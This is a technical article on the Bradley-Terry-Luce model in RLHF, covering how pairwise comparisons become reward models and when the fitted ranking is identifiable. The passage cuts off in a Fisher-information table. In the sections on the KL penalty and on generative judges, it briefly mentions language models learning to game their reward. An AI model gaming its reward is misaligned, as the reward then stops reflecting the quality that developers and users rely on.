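# The Bradley-Terry-Luce model in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what pairwise comparisons identify, and which fairness axioms the fitted ranking breaks

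## How human comparisons become a reward model

The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a single numerical score and assumes that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Chess federations rate players with a closely related model. For language models, the items are answers to a prompt (the user's request), and people judge which of two answers is better. Developers use the BTL model to turn these judgments into a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. They then train or steer the language model towards answers with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

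Developers train a reward model on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer. Paying people to write ideal answers for the model to imitate is slow, and many requests have no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that comparing two finished answers is often much easier.

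### Collecting the comparisons

The procedure starts with a language model that already answers questions in a usable form. Developers give it a prompt and sample two answers, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A human annotator reads both and marks the better one.

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL's answer was Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4's was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, with advice to check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

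The record of a comparison does not contain the annotator's reasons, and it usually does not contain the strength of the preference either. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes early work at Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a win or loss. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank at larger scale. An answer recorded as "chosen" may also be wrong, since the annotator may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers.

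One prompt can supply more than one pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for later work, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts. Pairs from the same prompt are very similar, and shuffling them in with the others made the reward model overfit, so the team averaged the loss over all of a prompt's pairs so that each prompt counted once.

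### The formula and the loss

For two items a and b with scores r_a and r_b, the BTL model sets

P(a preferred to b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_a) turns the first form into the second. The logistic function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88 and a lead of five gives 0.993.

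For a language model, the score becomes a reward r(x, y), which a neural network computes from the prompt x and the answer y. Developers usually build this network from a trained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The network condenses the prompt and answer into a list of features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a small open model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues observe that if the features stayed fixed, fitting the weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. In practice, training also adjusts the part of the network that produces the features.

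Fitting needs a measure of how badly the current rewards agree with a comparison. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.2 to the Ramaphosa answer and 0.4 to the Zuma answer. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the annotator's actual choice, the Ramaphosa answer, a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.690, and the loss is −ln 0.690 = 0.371. If the annotator had picked the Zuma answer, the probability would have been 0.310 and the loss 1.171. Each training step adjusts the network to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.310 in the actual case and 0.690 in the hypothetical one, so the rewards move more when the annotator's choice is less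 expected.

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, and the sum of this loss over the dataset is minus the logarithm of that product. The rewards with the lowest total loss are therefore the maximum likelihood fit, meaning the rewards under which the observed choices were most probable.

Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 prefer the first. If the model gives the first answer a probability p of winning, the log-likelihood is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.6. The fitted difference in rewards is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the average loss per comparison is 0.673. The loss would be 0.693 with a difference of zero, which treats the answers as equal, and 0.927 with a difference of 2, which gives a very low probability to the answer 40 people chose. Lambert warns against averaging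 the probabilities without taking logarithms. That average, 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), keeps growing until p reaches 1, so maximizing it would push the two rewards apart without limit, even though only 60 of the 100 people preferred the first answer.

Real datasets rarely contain a hundred judgments of one pair, so the reward model learns mostly from features that many pairs share.

### From rewards to a ranking, and from a ranking to behaviour

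Once fitted, the reward model assigns a number to any answer, including answers no annotator saw. Sorting the answers to a given prompt by reward gives a ranking.

Some uses of the reward model need only that ranking. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. In rejection sampling, developers collect the top-scoring answers and train the language model to imitate them.

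Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is an approximation, and optimising strongly against it produces answers that score well without being good.

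At the objective's exact optimum, which real training only approaches, the starting odds between two answers are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. For the 60:40 pair, d = 0.405, so if β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A language model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the majority's answer about 58 times as often as the other.

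Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It solves the same optimisation problem and still uses the BTL formula.

### History

Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929 to rate chess players who had not all played one another, and he fitted it by maximum likelihood. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while studying paired comparisons, and Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces modern RLHF to two groups who independently introduced learning from preferences into reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people choose between short clips of Atari play and trained a neural reward model on the choices. Work on language models followed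 from 2019, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the method for InstructGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it named RLHF as the training method.

### Present use

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. Developers increasingly use programs to check results where they can, as with a sum or a piece of code. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun uses rule-based checkers to reward logic, code and instruction following, and separately trains with a learned reward model on tasks without a checkable answer. The recipe in *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of learned reward because rules, though precise, cover only what a deterministic rule can express, which excludes qualities such as tone and tact.

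On tasks without a checkable answer, AI judges have partly replaced the plain BTL reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that reads the answers, writes a critique and then gives a verdict. NVIDIA's team adopted one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing several studies in which such judges generalised better than "traditional Bradley-Terry models" and so lowered the risk that the language model learns to game its reward. NVIDIA's later open recipes, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also use generative judges. Lambert, however, still calls the BTL reward model the most common kind, and writes that generative ones tend to trail existing reward models on benchmarks. The two claims can both hold, since accuracy on a benchmark and resistance to gaming in training are different properties. Outsiders can't tell which kind the leading closed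 models use, because their developers do not publish full recipes.

Another alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that an AI judge uses to check the answer. In an example that Lambert reprints, the prompt asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion is that the answer has exactly five, and another is that its language stimulates curiosity. *CDRRM* (2026) presents rubrics as the transparent replacement for an opaque BTL reward, though it still uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers. NVIDIA's newest recipe averages the judge's scores across the criteria instead of asking for one overall score.

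The newer methods still use much of the older one. Developers typically train a generative judge by checking whether its verdict matches a preference label, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). StepFun trained its judge on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like that of the scalar reward model. NVIDIA's training data include votes that users cast on a public website for comparing chatbots, and its October 2026 recipe adds newly collected preference data. Researchers also still compare new reward models with BTL ones. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), for example, lists a BTL-trained model, Skywork-Reward, among its leading baselines.

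One reason to use AI labels instead of human ones is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but with little systematic bias, and AI labels consistent but biased. He doubts that AI labels will ever fully replace human ones.

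The judges' verdicts also become numbers. StepFun's judge compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the answer wins. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the judge compares every pair of sampled answers, and the developers aggregate the results into rewards. Training therefore still depends on a ranking of answers, even where no BTL score produced it. Mathematical results about the BTL fit apply directly to scalar reward models, but for the judges they can at best suggest what to look for.

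### Two questions about the fit

The data do not fully determine the reward, because the loss contains only differences between rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 fit the South African comparison as well as 1.2 and 0.4. This ambiguity is harmless because it changes neither the ranking nor the trained model. There may be other ambiguities that matter more, depending on which answers people compared and whether their choices follow the BTL formula.

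The other question is why annotators disagree. Suppose again that 60 people in 100 prefer one answer and 40 the other. The first answer may be better, and the 40 people misjudged it. Or nobody misjudged anything and the two groups value different things, in which case fitting the reward settles a dispute between them much as an election would. If that happens even some of the time, one can ask whether the reward model's ranking treats the people behind the data acceptably. Social choice theorists, who study rules for combining many people's preferences into one, ask the same about voting rules.

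## What the Bradley-Terry-Luce model assumes

Luce derived the BTL formula from an assumption about how people choose from a set of options, but it also follows from an assumption about the errors people make when they judge each option.

### Luce's choice axiom

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Suppose people choosing among three answers pick a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%, so the odds of a over b are 5 to 3. If c is removed, the axiom requires those odds to stay the same, so people pick a over b 62.5% of the time. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, but Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one, about voting rules.

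To get from the axiom to the BTL model, assume that every option has some chance of being chosen, and let v_a be the probability that people pick a from the full list. The odds of a over b must be the same on a two-item menu as on the full list:

P(a over b) / P(b over a) = v_a / v_b.

P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1, so P(a over b) = v_a / (v_a + v_b). Writing r_a for ln v_a turns this into e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)), which is the BTL formula.

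The ratios also chain together. Since v_a/v_c equals v_a/v_b times v_b/v_c,

odds(a over c) = odds(a over b) × odds(b over c).

Under the model's product rule, odds multiply. If the odds that a beats b are 2 to 1 and the odds that b beats c are 3 to 1, then the odds that a beats c must be 6 to 1, so a beats c about 86% of the time, even if the two are never compared directly.

For pairwise data, the product rule is equivalent to the BTL model. If we take any item z as a reference and define r_a as the logarithm of odds(a over z), the product rule gives odds(a over b) = odds(a over z) × odds(z over b) = e^(r_a − r_b), which is the BTL formula. The choice axiom is stronger because it also covers larger menus. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical derivations use the axiom when data exist for every menu, and the product rule when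 people only ever choose between two options. Reward modelling normally has only pairwise data.

### Noisy judgments and the Gumbel distribution

The other derivation assumes that a person perceives each option's value with some error and picks the option with the higher perceived value. The perceived value of option a is U_a = r_a + ε_a, where r_a is its score and ε_a is the random error. Economists call this a random utility model. It becomes the BTL model if the errors are independent and each follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and its density is e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)).

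Suppose the perceived value of a is u. Then a wins if the perceived value of b falls below u, which has probability exp(−e^(−(u − r_b))). Weighting this by the density of u and adding up over all values of u gives

P(a over b) = ∫ e^(−(u − r_a)) exp(−e^(−(u − r_a))) exp(−e^(−(u − r_b))) du.

Now substitute t = e^(−u). The factor e^(−u) disappears into dt, and the two remaining exponentials combine:

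P(a over b) = ∫₀^∞ e^(r_a) exp(−t(e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))) dt = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)).

Each additional option adds one term to the denominator in the same calculation, so Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom on menus of any size. Yellott (1977) showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that other noise distributions give the same formula for pairs, and that the Gumbel is unique only once menus have three options. A good BTL fit to pairwise data therefore does not prove that people's errors are Gumbel.

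Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what this account assumes about annotators. Every answer has one true reward. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the reward of each of the two answers and picks the answer with the higher total, so the only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair. For the BTL formula to follow, the biases must be independent from one answer to the next and have the same spread for every answer. These are strong conditions, since an annotator who dislikes bulleted lists will mark down every answer that has them.

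Sun and colleagues add that the same formula follows if people agree on the scores and the randomness comes from the act of comparing. So a 60:40 split that fits the model perfectly could come from people who score the options differently, or from people who share the same scores but don't always choose the same way.

### Thurstone's normal noise

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparative judgment with normally distributed errors. The difference of two independent normal errors is also normal, so a beats b with probability Φ((r_a − r_b)/(s√2)), where s is the standard deviation of each error and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In the BTL model, the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, and their difference follows the logistic distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

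The two models make similar predictions unless a contest is one-sided. If a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, BTL predicts that a beats c 84.5% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 85.3%. If both rates are 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, so c's chance of beating a is more than twice as high under BTL.

The evidence on whether the logistic or the normal curve fits better is mixed. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic form's popularity to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience. But in *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) compared normal noise with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends BTL to full rankings. They used votes from a public election and people's rankings of sushi, and normal noise fitted both datasets better once there was a reasonable amount of data. The choice matters less for the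 order of the items, because the item with the higher score wins more than half the time under either model.

### Why a single score rules out cycles

Suppose a beats b and b beats c, each more than half the time. Both odds are above 1, so by the product rule the odds of a over c are larger than either. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that a beat c more than half the time.

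Weak transitivity does not depend on the Gumbel distribution. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is symmetric around zero. The option with the higher score therefore wins more than half the time, so the majority preferences between pairs follow the order of the scores.

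Independence alone is not enough for the model to hold, as Efron's dice show. Die A has faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, die B has six 3s, die C has 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2, and die D has 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1. The rolls are independent, yet A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability two thirds. The dice differ in spread as well as average, and a single score for each die cannot represent both.

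BTL is easy to fit because its log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it has no false peaks where a fitting algorithm can get stuck. Makhijani and Ugander studied a large class of models that describe each item by a list of numbers and compute the chance of one item beating another by a single function f of their two lists, where f(a, b) + f(b, a) = 1. They proved that if the log-likelihood of any model in this class is concave in those numbers, the model cannot produce such cycles.

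There is also a shorter proof. Let A, B and C be the lists of numbers for three items, and let M be their average. Suppose the items form a cycle, so that f(A, B), f(B, C) and f(C, A) are all above one half. The average of the inputs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) is (M, M), because each item appears once in each position. Since log f is concave, f(M, M) is at least the geometric mean of the three probabilities, so it is also above one half. But f(M, M) + f(M, M) = 1, so f(M, M) is exactly one half, which is a contradiction.

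The restriction to functions of item parameters matters because a table with a separate probability for every pair also has a concave log-likelihood, yet can represent any cycle. However, such a table cannot predict the results for pairs that nobody has compared. The theorem matters less in reward modelling than in classical statistics. A neural network computes the rewards, and the likelihood is not concave in the network's weights even under BTL, so developers do not lose concavity by switching to a model that allows cycles.

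### Near-duplicates

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960 with an example about similar options. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2023) gives the version that is now standard. Suppose travellers split evenly between a car and a blue bus, and the operator adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. One would expect half the travellers to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses. But Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay even, and the red bus is as attractive as the blue one, so each option gets a third of the travellers, and the car's share falls from a half.

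The problem also arises when annotators compare only two answers at a time. Suppose b′ is a copy of answer b with one wrong date corrected. Against a very different answer a, suppose b wins 50% of the time and b′ wins 52%, because most people decide on style and coverage. The product rule then implies that b′ beats b only 52% of the time. But when b and b′ are side by side, the date is the only difference, and nearly everyone will choose b′.

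In random utility terms, the errors on the two copies, b and b′, are correlated. An annotator who likes the style of b also likes it in b′, so that part of the error cancels out and a small difference in quality determines which one the annotator chooses.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The site's leaderboard gives every model one BTL score. The team took 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, dropped the ties, and estimated a factor k that multiplies the score gap between related models. Under BTL, k is 1. The estimate was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes of one generation (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same company (1.01 to 1.19). A factor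 of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%.

For example, Llama 3 70B beat its sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave factors between 1.15 and 1.24. The misfit did not change the order of the leaderboard. Correcting for it moved no model by more than 8 Elo points and swapped no pair of siblings, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models.

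The same team tested Debreu's original menu effect with AI judges. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges picked the best answer from menus of two or three. When the third answer was a near-copy of one of the other two, it took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Compared with adding an unrelated answer of similar strength, adding the near-copy raised the log-odds of the dissimilar answer over the resembled one by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16), or about 10% in the odds. But comparing choices within each prompt shrank the shift to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), and it remained clear for only two of the four judges. Some of the pooled effect probably arises because sibling models do well and badly on the same prompts.

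Reward models score answers to a given prompt, whereas the leaderboard scores a model across all prompts, so Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible because training pairs often consist of two samples from the same language model. In human comparisons of summaries, they found a factor of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) for such pairs, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone.

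### A population with different tastes

Annotators' pooled choices may not follow the BTL model even if each annotator follows it exactly. Suppose 60% of annotators have the scores a = 2, b = 1, c = 0 and the other 40% have b = 2, c = 1, a = 0. The pooled probability that one option beats another is the average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by group size.

| Comparison | The 60% group | The 40% group | Pooled |
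|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.486 |
| b over c | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| a over c | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.636 |

The pooled odds are 0.947 for a over b and 2.718 for b over c. Their product is 2.57, so the product rule predicts that a beats c 72% of the time. The true pooled odds are 1.75, which is a probability of 63.6%. The product rule holds within each of the two groups but fails for the pooled data, because the logistic function is nonlinear and averaging the groups' probabilities is not the same as averaging their scores. No set of three scores reproduces all three pooled probabilities, so a BTL fit has to trade off errors among them.

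This population still has a consistent majority order, with b first, a second and c last, but some populations do not. Suppose three groups of equal size have the orders a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b, and each group gives its items the scores 2, 1 and 0. Then a beats b with a pooled probability of (0.731 + 0.119 + 0.731)/3 = 0.527, and by symmetry b beats c and c beats a with the same probability. This is a probabilistic version of the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, in which every voter has a consistent order but the majority does not. Under the product rule, the odds of a beating c would be 1.24, but the actual odds are 0.90.

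### Intransitivity in preference data

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, searched for such patterns in the choices of seven open-weight language models. The models compared pairs from four sets of 50 items, judging which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had asked the public about the same dilemmas. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the prompt.

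The researchers ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far the triples fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared this shortfall with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets where the chance of winning depended only on the gap in average win rate. The real shortfall was larger for nearly every combination of model and task, even when they held the wording and order of the prompt fixed. The typical excess over the simulated shortfall was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

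In one case, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Strong transitivity can also fail without a cycle like this one, for example when a usually beats b and b usually beats c, but a beats c less often than a beats b.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each model's choices are a mixture of several BTL orderings. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. Fitting a mixture to the public's own Moral Machine choices produced three groups. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to spare children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favoured doctors, executives and people who were obeying the law. The third, with the remaining 15%, matched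 neither pattern.

The researchers' evidence against a single ordering is strong for several of the models, but their claim to have ruled out one ordering under any independent noise is broader than their test supports. Their simulation approximates gaps in score with gaps in average win rate. They also acknowledge that correlated errors, like those on near-duplicates, could produce some of the violations. A mixture of orderings doesn't always reflect different values, either. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations required several orderings because the model was inconsistent about a fact, sometimes placing Denver third in the country and sometimes forty-first.

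AI judges that compare chatbot answers show cycles too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found cycles in all four of their scenarios with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and generally more when the competing models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was even less consistent. Both judges are now old, but the finding is still relevant wherever developers turn an AI judge's pairwise verdicts into rewards.

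Human votes, by contrast, show little sign of cyclic preferences between whole chatbots, although the BTL scores get some of the odds wrong. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a model that can represent cycles to the Chatbot Arena votes. It lowered the average log loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and it did worse than plain BTL on pairs of chatbots it had not seen.

It is much harder to test whether the same holds for individual answers. Sun and colleagues note that a typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, so it contains no triples for checking the product rule. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several answers to the same prompt, but a ranking cannot record a cycle, even if the annotator's pairwise choices would have formed one.

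## When comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items

Even if the BTL model holds exactly for a fixed list of items, such as ten answers to one prompt, comparisons may not determine the items' scores. If people compare the wrong pairs, some differences between scores are unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data on those pairs can't determine them. If the results are too one-sided, the maximum likelihood fit has no finite solution, although more data of the same kind would eventually produce one. A finite, unique fit can still be imprecise if it rests on few comparisons or on a long chain of them.

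### What unlimited data would settle

Even unlimited comparisons of a pair would reveal only the probability that each item wins. So if two lists of scores give the same probabilities for every compared pair, no amount of data on those pairs can distinguish the two lists. A quantity is identifiable if every list of scores that matches the true probabilities of the compared pairs gives it the same value.

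By this definition, no item's score is identifiable on its own, because adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Software removes the ambiguity with a convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the common choices as making the scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero.

With unlimited data, comparisons identify every difference between scores if the comparison graph is connected. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each probability p corresponds to exactly one difference, ln(p/(1 − p)). If people compare a with b and b with c, the data determine r_a − r_b and r_b − r_c, which sum to r_a − r_c. The same addition works along any path, and a connected graph has a path between every two items. If the graph is in two pieces, adding a constant to every score in one piece doesn't change the probability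 for any compared pair, so the data do not determine the differences between the pieces.

In *Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons*, Fotakis, Kalavasis and Tzamos (2023) require the compared pairs to contain a spanning tree, a set of n − 1 pairs that links all n items without loops. Ten items form 45 pairs, but 9 that form a spanning tree are enough. The model then implies the probabilities for the other 36, and comparing those as well would test the product rule.

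### The unit of the scores

The formula σ(r_a − r_b) assumes a particular level of noise in people's judgments. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, make this assumption explicit by dividing the difference by a noise level s, so that a beats b with probability σ((r_a − r_b)/s). Doubling s and all the scores leaves every probability the same. Comparisons therefore identify only the ratio of a score difference to the noise, and we have to assume a value for s to get scores. The BTL model sets s to 1, so a one-point lead means odds of about 2.72 to 1. Chess ratings use a smaller unit, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

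A 75% win rate could come from a modest gap in quality and careful judges, or from a gap twice as large and judges with twice the noise. If two groups of annotators share the same scores and judge the same pair, comparing their win rates gives their relative noise. For example, when one group picks the better answer 75% of the time, a group with twice the noise picks it 63% of the time. But the two win rates do not determine how noisy either group is in absolute terms.

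Comparisons would identify even less without noise. People would always choose the better item, so every probability would be 0 or 1, and the data would give the order of the items but not the size of the gaps between their scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers preference strength from how long annotators take to answer, since faster choices often reflect stronger preferences. With 61 to 83% of the data, the method matched a standard BTL fit in simulations.

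### Three items in a chain

Suppose people compare a with b four times and a wins three. They also compare b with c four times, and b wins three. Nobody compares a with c.

At the maximum likelihood scores, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses this property. For a, it means 4σ(r_a − r_b) = 3, so a beats b with probability 0.75 and r_a − r_b = ln 3, or 1.099. For c, it means 4σ(r_c − r_b) = 1, so r_b − r_c is also ln 3. Adding the two differences gives r_a − r_c = ln 9, or 2.197. The model therefore predicts that a beats c with probability σ(ln 9) = 0.9, although the two were never compared.

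This prediction depends on the product rule, and Thurstone's normal noise would give 91.1% instead. The data cannot show which is right, because a chain includes no extra pair that would test the prediction. If people had also compared a with c and a had won only 60% of the time, the fit would be a compromise between the observed win rates that also depends on how often people compared each pair.

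### When the fit has no finite answer

Now suppose that a wins all four comparisons with b. Matching expected to actual wins would require 4σ(r_a − r_b) = 4, but no finite difference gives a probability of 1. The loss on these four comparisons is 1.25 when a leads by one point, 0.027 when it leads by five and 0.0002 when it leads by ten. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so no finite lead minimizes it, and the lead that a fitting program returns depends on when the program stops. Butler and Whelan warn that this is the usual reason such a program reaches its iteration limit.

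In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford showed that the fit is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) also credits Zermelo's 1929 paper with this result.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no item in group B has ever beaten an item in group A, and raise all of A's scores by the same amount. The predicted probabilities within each group stay the same. If items from the two groups have been compared, the item from A won every time, so raising A's scores always lowers the loss and there is no minimum. If they have never been compared, the loss does not change, so the fit is not unique.

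The condition is also sufficient. *ChoiceRank* (2016), a paper on inferring preferences from network traffic, gives a proof that also applies here. If the scores spread apart without limit, the gap between some higher group and some lower group must also grow without limit. Under Ford's condition, some item in the lower group has beaten one in the higher group, so the loss on that comparison grows without limit. The scores with the lowest loss therefore lie within a bounded range. They are also unique up to a shift, because on a connected graph the loss curves upwards in every direction except the one that changes all the scores equally.

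Unlike identifiability, which depends on which items were compared, Ford's condition depends on who won. In the chain, if the true win rates are 75%, a wins all four of its comparisons with b about 32% of the time. The fit is finite in 46% of datasets with four comparisons per pair, and in 99.4% with twenty. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) generalizes this result to any connected graph, where the chance of a finite fit approaches 1 as the number of comparisons for each joined pair grows.

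Butler and Whelan also worked out what the fit predicts when Ford's condition fails. Their result uses a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If a path of arrows leads from one item to another but not back, the fitted probability that the first item beats the second is 1. If there is no path in either direction, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with the data. This can happen even on a connected graph. For example, if a and c have each beaten b every time but have never been compared with each other, both their scores grow without bound, and the results don't determine which is ahead. Further comparisons with b would eventually determine the order, since b would start to win some.

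### Separate groups, and what a penalty does

We can add two items, d and e, to the original chain, where a and b each won three out of four. People compare d and e only with each other, and d wins three out of four. The fit gives r_d − r_e = ln 3 but does not determine where the pair ranks relative to a, b and c. Moving the pair from top to bottom with this gap fixed produces five rankings without ties: d e a b c, d a e b c, a d b e c, a b d c e, and a b c d e. All five fit the data equally well, and more comparisons of the same pairs, however many, would not distinguish between them.

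A common remedy for both infinite and undetermined scores is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large scores to the loss. One such penalty is (α/2) × (the sum of the squared scores), where α is a small positive number. When the data determine the fit, a small penalty barely changes it. With α = 0.01, the difference r_a − r_b in the original chain falls from 1.099 to 1.084, and the predicted win rate of a over c falls from 90% to 89.7%.

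If a wins all four comparisons with b, the penalty makes the fit finite, but the answer depends heavily on α.

| Penalty α | Lead of a over b | Predicted win rate of a over b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.85 | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.73 | 99.1% |
| 0.001 | 6.72 | 99.9% |

The order of a and b is the same in every row, so the choice of α doesn't matter to anyone who needs only the ranking. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between their scores, which here depends largely on the choice of α.

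A penalty of any size has the same effect for the separate pair. Shifting all the scores in a group by the same amount changes the penalty but not the fit to the data, so the penalised scores average zero within each group. As α shrinks, the scores of a, b and c approach 1.099, 0 and −1.099, and those of d and e approach 0.549 and −0.549. The combined ranking is a, d, b, e, c.

No comparison supports placing d above b. That order comes from the penalty, which amounts to assuming that the two groups are equally good on average. If d and e were both excellent answers from a stronger language model, the ranking would be wrong. More comparisons within the groups would not expose the error, but comparing a with d a few times would.

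Shah and colleagues instead keep every score between −B and B for some known B. Bong and Rinaldo note that such a fit always exists, but a score that would have run to infinity now stops at the bound, so B determines its value, as α did. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adds a small number ε to the win counts. With ε = 0.1, a record of four wins to none becomes 4.1 to 0.1, and the lead is ln 41, or about 3.71.

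### How precise the fit is

The precision of the fitted scores depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the scores move away from the truth. If item a beats item b with probability p, each comparison between them contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the difference in their scores. That is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.19 for a win rate of 75%, 0.09 for 90% and about 0.01 for 99%. Lopsided contests add little information because their results are nearly certain in advance.

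For a whole dataset, the information forms a matrix. Each compared pair has a weight, equal to its number of comparisons times p(1 − p). The matrix has minus this weight in the pair's off-diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the weights on that item's edges. Mathematicians call it the weighted Laplacian of the comparison graph. In the original chain, each of the two edges has weight 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75, which gives:

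| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
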